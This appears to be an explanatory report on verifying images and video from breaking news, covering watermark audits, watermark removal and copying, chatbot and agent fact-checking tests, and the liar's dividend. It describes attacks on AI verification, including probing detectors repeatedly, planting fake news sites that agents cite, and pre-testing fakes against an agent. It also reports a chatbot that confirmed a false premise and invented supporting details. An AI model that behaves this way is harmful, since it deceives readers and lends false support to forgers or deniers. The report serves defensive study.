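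This is good evidence that software can easily detect the contradiction when the watermark is readable, but weaker evidence of how the audit would perform in a newsroom. The 3,500 files came from only 500 pictures, and even with no errors in 500 independent trials, the true error rate could be as high as 0.6%. None of the files was a genuine photograph with a camera's signature, so the study didn't test the "authenticated content" quadrant and can't show how often the audit would wrongly flag an honest photographer's picture.

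The study also used only still images and a single watermark. The researchers knew which payload to look for, whereas a newsroom would need a detector for every company's mark. They signed the manifests with a certificate they had made themselves, and the Verify website showed a warning that the issuer was unrecognised. A trusted certificate would remove the warning, but the attacker would first have to get approved software to sign a manifest that omits the AI origin. Nemecek and colleagues expect a light edit in a program such as Photoshop to be enough, but they didn't test this.

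The audit's most serious limit is that it works only if the watermark survives. If an attacker removes the watermark, the picture moves from "authenticated fake" to "authenticated content", with no contradiction left to detect. Nemecek and colleagues consider this arguably more dangerous than the contradiction itself.

They suggest that C2PA could require signing software to look for existing watermarks before it issues a manifest, which would stop the simplest version of the trick. Meanwhile, a verifier can compare the manifest and watermark results by hand. EBU Spotlight reports that Gemini now checks Content Credentials as well as SynthID.

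### Making real pictures look synthetic

A verifier who treats every AI watermark as proof of deception gives attackers an easy way to discredit real pictures. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, a term that also covers making a synthetic picture look real.

Their main example is the trivial AI edit from the previous section, which erased a mark on a wall in a genuine photograph. If the editing software also adds a watermark, a tool that reads only the watermark will report that AI made or modified the picture. An official who wanted to dismiss a real photograph of the street explosion could post such a copy and invite reporters to test it, without having to forge a watermark.

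Some real photographs will acquire an AI watermark without any attack. Young and colleagues note that photo apps may apply AI touch-ups without the user realising. Suppose half of fakes and 5% of real photographs carry an AI watermark. Finding one multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 10. If only 0.1% of real photographs carried one, it would multiply the odds by 500. As AI editing becomes routine, a watermark will still show that someone used an AI tool, but it will be weaker evidence that the scene never happened.

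Young and colleagues' proposed remedy is to show the original picture and the changed area, which requires the full manifest. A watermark can lead a verifier to the manifest, but if a platform has compressed the picture, the picture's hash won't match the stored manifest. The result then counts as low confidence, and a public tool following their advice wouldn't show it.

Attackers can also misuse AI detectors, which look for signs of generation instead of a deliberate mark. Someone can generate a close imitation of a real picture, then use a detector's correct "AI" verdict on the imitation to dispute the original. The best answer to either attack is to produce the unaltered photograph, preferably with a signature from the time it was taken. A fingerprint search may find an earlier copy if somebody registered one, and comparing the two versions would show what changed.

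### Removing and copying watermarks

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that watermarks are unreliable against a capable attacker. Young and colleagues cite methods that remove watermarks almost perfectly, with little loss of picture or sound quality. The winner of one removal contest used a generative model to rebuild each picture without its mark. Nemecek and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks. Ordinary AI editing can also destroy marks designed to survive cropping and compression.

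How well SynthID resists such attacks is less clear. Indicator reported in May 2026 that websites already claimed to remove its marks. Google disputes that these methods work, according to *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make the main attacks on their system as difficult and expensive as they can.

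An attacker can also try to copy a mark from an AI-generated picture onto a real one. Researchers have done this with open-source watermarks. Young and colleagues describe it as difficult but possible, especially with machine learning. To defend against this, Google makes each mark depend on the picture that contains it, so the mark is less likely to work on another. If Google also required a fingerprint match with its record of generated pictures, a copied mark on an unrelated photograph would usually fail. The fingerprint check works only while Google keeps the fingerprint, and it wouldn't protect a real photograph that someone had passed through Google's editor.

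Public detectors help attackers as well as verifiers. An attacker who can test a file without limit can keep altering it slightly until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Young and colleagues therefore recommended that companies add extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate secret keys, before opening a detector to everyone. Google's login requirement and daily limits slow this attack, but a group with many accounts could get around them.

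### Generators that leave no mark

A forger may not need to remove a watermark, because SynthID covers only the companies that have adopted it. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, Kakao, NVIDIA, OpenAI and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, as partners. Meta has its own watermarks, and Google doesn't list them among those its detector can read. Files made before a company adopted SynthID don't carry the mark.

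Open-weight models are a more lasting problem because people who run them on their own computers can switch the watermark off. Nemecek and colleagues disabled Stable Diffusion XL's built-in watermark so that it wouldn't interfere with their test.

Watermarks are therefore most useful against people who use popular products and don't try to hide it, as seems true of many who post fakes during breaking news. A forger could use a model that adds no watermark to make a coordinated set of fakes, such as two camera angles and a satellite picture. SynthID would find no watermark in any of them, and the second and third clean results would add almost no evidence to the first.

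## How people and AI systems reach a verdict in time

Suppose a verifier has checked the clip of the street explosion. The street matches the map, no detector finds a watermark, and one shadow looks wrong. Somebody still has to decide what to do with the clip while it is spreading. Newsrooms, expert panels and AI systems make this decision differently, especially when the checks disagree.

### What a newsroom checks first

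Mudslides and flash floods struck Nepal at about half past eight on the morning of 26 August 2026, and the first misattributed video was online by lunchtime. *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (Borkotoky, 2026) describes how fact-checkers dealt with a popular clip of an elephant pulling a drowning man to safety. They first found that no news outlet had reported such a rescue, and then that the clip had been online since 9 August, so it couldn't show the floods. They had already ruled it out by the time a detector labelled it AI-generated.

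The same order works when no AI is involved and a detector would find nothing wrong. During floods in Assam, India, a video supposedly showed victims' bodies. A reverse image search traced it to an Instagram user who often posts staged scenes and had uploaded this one more than two weeks before the floods began.

The order of checks affects how long a verdict takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reverse image search takes 3 minutes and settles 40% of cases, while geolocation takes an hour and settles 60%. Searching first takes an average of 3 + 0.6 × 60 = 39 minutes. Starting with geolocation takes 60 + 0.4 × 3, or about 61. If the checks succeed independently of each other, the fastest approach is to start with the one that has the highest chance of settling the case per minute it takes.

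Checks that seem to conflict may be testing different things, so counting how many fall on each side is a poor way to decide. For example, news reports confirmed that an attack had damaged the tower in Riyadh, while a watermark showed that AI had made or edited the video of it. If two checks do contradict each other about the same thing, the newsroom can look for an innocent explanation and meanwhile report only what doesn't depend on the clip.

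Publishing too early can lead to mistakes, as newsrooms found after the explosion at Al-Ahli hospital. Columbia Journalism Review described contradictory investigations followed by corrections. The Reuters Institute article advises investigators to document every step and source so that others can repeat the work. This also helps resolve disputes, because two teams can compare notes and find where they diverged.

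### Sending hard cases to a panel

Many newsrooms have no forensic specialist. In March 2023 WITNESS launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists, fact-checkers and human-rights workers with experts in media forensics and deepfakes. According to WITNESS's form for prospective members, *Expression of interest*, the Force takes some of the most difficult cases, including real footage that someone has called a deepfake, and its members use independent judgment. WITNESS's *Reality Check* announced a regional version in Brazil to prepare for the country's October 2026 election.

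WITNESS found that some of the most advanced detection tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases it analysed, for reasons including heavy compression and a lack of suitable training data. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary clips, since the Force takes hard cases. WITNESS (2025) describes an easy case, in which a person speaks directly to the camera with clear sound and no background noise. Detectors do very well on such clips, but few disputed clips are like that.

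The experts WITNESS consulted about the Borhan Street video never agreed with those who had matched it to the map, and WITNESS reported the case as unsolved. This was more useful than a majority vote, because specialists who examine the same blurry copy do not make independent judgments. If a panel explains what each expert relied on, the newsroom at least knows whether to look for a sharper copy, another witness or a picture of the damage.

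An inconclusive result should not change anyone's estimate of how likely an item is to be real, but the public may not treat it that way. Tech Policy Press' *Five Real World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection* warns that when detection tools contradict each other, people lose trust in all evidence.

### Asking a chatbot

Chatbots answer in seconds but can fail to identify fakes. WITNESS's staff tested several in late 2025, according to the Reuters Institute article. ChatGPT suggested two real border crossings, Erez and Kerem Shalom, as possible locations for the generated "Gaza border" clip, but did not identify the clip as artificial. ChatGPT and Gemini both treated a generated security-camera picture of Times Square as genuine and cited its landmarks as confirmation.

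Gemini also accepted the false October timestamp on the supermarket in Kut, which had burned down in July, on the grounds that the shadows and street activity fitted the printed hour. Gemini's answers mentioned the fire only after the testers asked whether the picture showed the building as it looked now.

The wording of a question could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when the testers asked about it neutrally. When the testers said they had read that it showed the Los Angeles fires, Gemini confirmed this and made up supporting details.

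Chatbots did better in tests from 2026, at least on written claims. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions to six chatbots with web access in July. The questions were about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the search results.

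In an older NewsGuard test, the share of false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to The Decoder. The two tests used different questions, so the difference between 35% and NPR's figure doesn't measure how much chatbots have improved.

Pictures from breaking news remain harder. In February 2026 Full Fact (2026) began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about false claims just before publishing its own articles on them. Over five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Three of the models said an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair window was real. A model made the opposite mistake, calling real footage AI-generated, in only one of the 33 cases. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so these counts don't give an error rate.

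Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said that its Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. OpenAI also said the test didn't reflect ordinary use of ChatGPT. These are fair objections, but Google ran its own test after it heard about the errors, when Full Fact's articles were online and several chatbots had corrected their answers by citing them. A chatbot that repeats a fact-checker's verdict is useful to readers, but it can't replace the fact-checker in the first few hours.

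### Agents that search before they answer

An AI agent can plan its own investigation and carry it out with tools. In *EVISCENE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave their agent, EviScene, a single picture with no caption and a general instruction to verify it. At each step, the agent writes brief reasoning and chooses a tool. It can zoom in, read lettering, search the web, run a reverse image search, open a page or compare the picture with a reference photograph. It adds each result to its notes before the next step. After at most 24 actions, it labels the scene "supported" or "refuted" and cites the evidence.

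The label depends on whether the scene is factually correct, not on whether AI made the picture. For example, a picture may depict a museum's opening when records show the building was still under construction. The agent has to find evidence about that stage of the project, so an article about the museum is not enough.

The test set had 377 supported and 1,150 refuted pictures. Wang and colleagues blocked fact-checking websites so the agent couldn't copy a human verdict. They recorded how often the agent reached the right verdict and how often it also gave sufficient evidence. The table shows some of the results and the likelihood ratio calculated from them.

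| System | Supported pictures accepted | Refuted pictures rejected | Right verdict with sufficient evidence | Likelihood ratio of "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 without tools | 79.6% | 72.2% | 3.7% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 as an agent | 83.8% | 72.4% | 50.5% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash without tools | 71.6% | 79.7% | 9.1% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash as an agent | 84.4% | 78.8% | 42.9% | 4.0 |
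| Qwen3.5-9B as an agent | 51.2% | 93.5% | 42.9% | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B as an agent, with extra training | 80.1% | 78.0% | 52.3% | 3.6 |

Searching improved the explanations far more than the verdicts. GPT-5.5 was right about as often without tools, but it rarely gave an editor anything to check. In about a quarter of cases, even the best agent reached the right verdict without giving sufficient evidence, so an editor needs to open the cited pages.

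Extra training made the small Qwen model more balanced, but it also made the "supported" label weaker evidence. Before the training, the model rejected nearly half of the supported pictures but also accepted few refuted ones. A newsroom with plenty of other footage might prefer that stricter version.

A ratio of 3 or 4 is modest and would raise even odds to a probability of 75% or 80%. Newer models may do better, since those in the table came out between February and August 2026. The scores for evidence also depend on Gemini 3.7 Flash, an AI system that graded the answers, including its own, and helped to train the Qwen agent.

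Without web search, the share of correct verdicts backed by sufficient evidence fell from 52.3% to 35.9%. It was 40.0% without image searches and 46.0% when the agent couldn't read source pages or compare reference pictures.

### When a detector makes the verdict worse

In *Fact or Fake?* (2026), Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues tested whether a deepfake detector helps an agent judge a picture together with its caption. Their agent first gathers evidence with search and image-analysis tools. Two copies of a language model then debate the claim, one trying to refute it and the other to support it. Each copy gives a label, its confidence in that label and the evidence it relies on. If a copy cites no new evidence in a round, the system multiplies its confidence by a factor below 1. A factor of 0.5 would reduce 80% confidence to 40%.

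A third model acts as judge. If the judge's own confidence is too low, the system combines the labels from the first stage instead.

The table gives F1 scores, for which 1 is perfect, on two collections of true and false claims.

| System | MMFakeBench | DGM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best detector alone | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Agent with a detector | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Agent without a detector | 0.81 | 0.55 |

Adding the detector made the agent worse on both collections. In one case, someone had swapped a face in a photograph so well that the detector labeled the photo real with high confidence. The agent then stopped examining the photo early, both debaters cited the detector, and the judge accepted the false claim.

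Whether AI made a picture, which the detector estimates, is a separate question from whether the accompanying claim is true. Most false claims in MMFakeBench concern the text or the context, and many use real photographs. If a detector passes 90% of pictures with true claims and 80% of pictures with false ones, a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only about 1.1. An agent that treats a pass as strong support for the claim will make mistakes it would have avoided without the detector. This is a good reason to keep the two questions separate, though detectors may still help determine whether AI made a picture.

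In *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 15,154 news items with separate labels for whether each story is true and whether it contains AI-generated material. Some true stories have generated pictures, so a system can't do well by assuming that every story with generated material is false.

EviScene and the debating agent also have to choose a verdict even when the evidence conflicts. EviScene has two labels, and the debating agent has four: real, false in the text, false in the picture, and false in both. Neither can answer "unresolved", which was WITNESS's answer about Borhan Street. An agent that a newsroom relies on should have that option.

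### When the search results are fake too

Outside sources give an agent independent evidence only if the forger didn't write them. NewsGuard asked chatbots how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach the president. Microsoft's Copilot repeated a false figure of 8 million and cited AmigoNews, part of a network of 13 fake news sites that China's government reportedly controls. DeepSeek repeated a similar claim from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. In the NPR test, ChatGPT did much better on a question about such a petition, noting that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data.

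AI-generated sites that look like news are cheap to create, and some people create them for money. Regent (2026), in *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit*, reports a finding by Britain's Alan Turing Institute that Channel3Now, the website that first published a false name for the suspect in the 2024 Southport murders, existed to generate income. The report on the case gives a count of more than 2,000 such sites.

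A small amount of planted material can greatly weaken a search. Suppose an agent finds several supporting pages for 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Finding such pages then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 18. If forgers plant equally convincing pages for 30% of false claims, that multiplier falls to about 3. Reading more pages doesn't help if the forgers wrote those too.

The debating agent's rule for discounting repeated evidence doesn't protect against this. An argument that cites a new page gets full weight, so ten pages from one network could keep an argument at full strength for ten rounds. To prevent that, an agent would have to group pages by owner and original source, and count each group once. It could also give more weight to copies that an independent archive saved before the event.

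Real contamination already affects results. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers from Anthropic's Claude when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. NPR also cites a working paper by the researcher Morgan Wack and colleagues, which found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, as is often the case when news first breaks. EviScene's test ran on the live web but did not include pages planted to mislead it, so its scores don't show how well it would resist them.

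### Volume, speed and cost

In data that Chrysidis and colleagues collected from X, the number of AI-generated images that drew a Community Note rose from 1,524 in 2023 to 3,822 in 2024 and 5,520 in 2025. These counts include only the images that volunteers noticed, and X's feature for annotating media was new in 2023, so the true growth may have been different.

AI-generated posts also spread unusually well. Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for the month, and calculated

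V = share of viral posts that are AI-generated / share of all posts that are AI-generated

V averaged 1.56 for images and 1.25 for videos. If 10% of a month's misleading images were AI-generated, a V of 1.56 would mean they made up 15.6% of the viral ones. Genuine images with false captions had a V of 0.91.

Corrections usually arrive after much of the spread has happened. The median time to a first note was 11.7 hours for AI-generated images and 9.4 hours for miscaptioned ones. Chrysidis and colleagues cite research that found no significant drop in engagement after X introduced notes to the whole platform, probably because the notes appeared too late. Once someone had written a note, however, raters agreed more readily about AI-generated videos than about other videos.

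Some volunteers now use chatbots to write these notes and link to answers from Grok or ChatGPT as evidence. This may speed up the first note, but if the chatbot is wrong, the note can make the mistake look like a second opinion.

Cheap agents could save newsrooms a lot of work. In the earlier example, where one clip in 50 is fake and a full check takes an hour, checking everything takes 50 hours per fake. If an agent with the error rates of the trained Qwen model screened 1,000 such clips first, it would flag about 195 real clips and 16 fakes. People would then spend 211 hours checking the flagged clips, or about 13 hours per fake found. The agent would miss the other four fakes, probably including the most carefully made. The actual savings could be smaller, because EviScene's test used still pictures and most video takes longer to examine.

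A forger can use the same agent to test fakes before posting them. If each attempt independently had a 22% chance of passing, the forger would need about 4.5 attempts on average, which would cost about $11 at MAGI-2's price of $2.40 a clip, plus the cost of running the agent. Cheap verification therefore helps newsrooms catch up with recycled footage and careless fakes, which make up most of what they see. It helps much less against forgers who test their fakes first, unless the newsroom also has evidence that the forger can't consult.

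### Real footage dismissed as fake

The spread of fakes also helps people who want to deny something real. In September 2025 a video showed a bag falling from an upper window of the White House. The White House press office had indicated that the video was real and that a contractor was doing maintenance, but Donald Trump told reporters it was probably AI-generated. According to the Associated Press, Trump added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

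In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians can keep support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. In five survey experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Politicians who did this kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The tactic worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video.

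These experiments are good evidence that the liar's dividend exists, and some evidence that video limits it. But they took place before anyone could make a convincing video from a one-sentence prompt for a few dollars. Viewers may now find it easier to believe that a real video is fake, so the result for video needs testing again.

AI systems can give these denials false support. When Full Fact asked Gemini 3.1 Pro about footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates, it labelled the footage AI-generated, and it did so again after Full Fact had published its article. Viewers had good reason to reject the false caption circulating with the footage, but the fire was real. Someone who wanted to deny the fire could have quoted the chatbot.

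### Choosing between false alarms and missed fakes

A stricter test catches more fakes but rejects more real footage. Let p be the probability that a clip is fake, M the harm of publishing a fake and F the harm of rejecting a real clip. Rejecting the clip does less expected harm than publishing it if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

If publishing a fake would be four times as harmful as rejecting a real clip, a newsroom should reject any clip with more than a 20% chance of being fake. If the clip is the only footage of an attack on civilians, rejecting it when it is real may be as harmful as publishing a fake, and the threshold would rise to 50%.

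A detector that catches more fakes can also flag many more real images. In tests by Chrysidis and colleagues, Gemma 3 caught 70% of AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 31% of real ones, compared with 55% and 15% for GPT-5-mini. If one image in 50 is fake, Gemma 3 catches 15 more fakes in every 5,000 images but raises about 780 more false alarms, or roughly 50 for each extra fake. That may be worthwhile if a flag only leads to a three-minute search, but it would be very harmful if a platform deleted every flagged image or labelled it as fake.

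Besides publishing a clip or calling it fake, newsrooms can hold it for an hour or report the event without it. Holding a real clip usually does little harm if other evidence of the event exists. Publicly calling a real clip fake can discredit the person who filmed it and let the people it incriminates quote the newsroom's verdict, so newsrooms need much stronger evidence to call a clip fake than to decide not to publish it.
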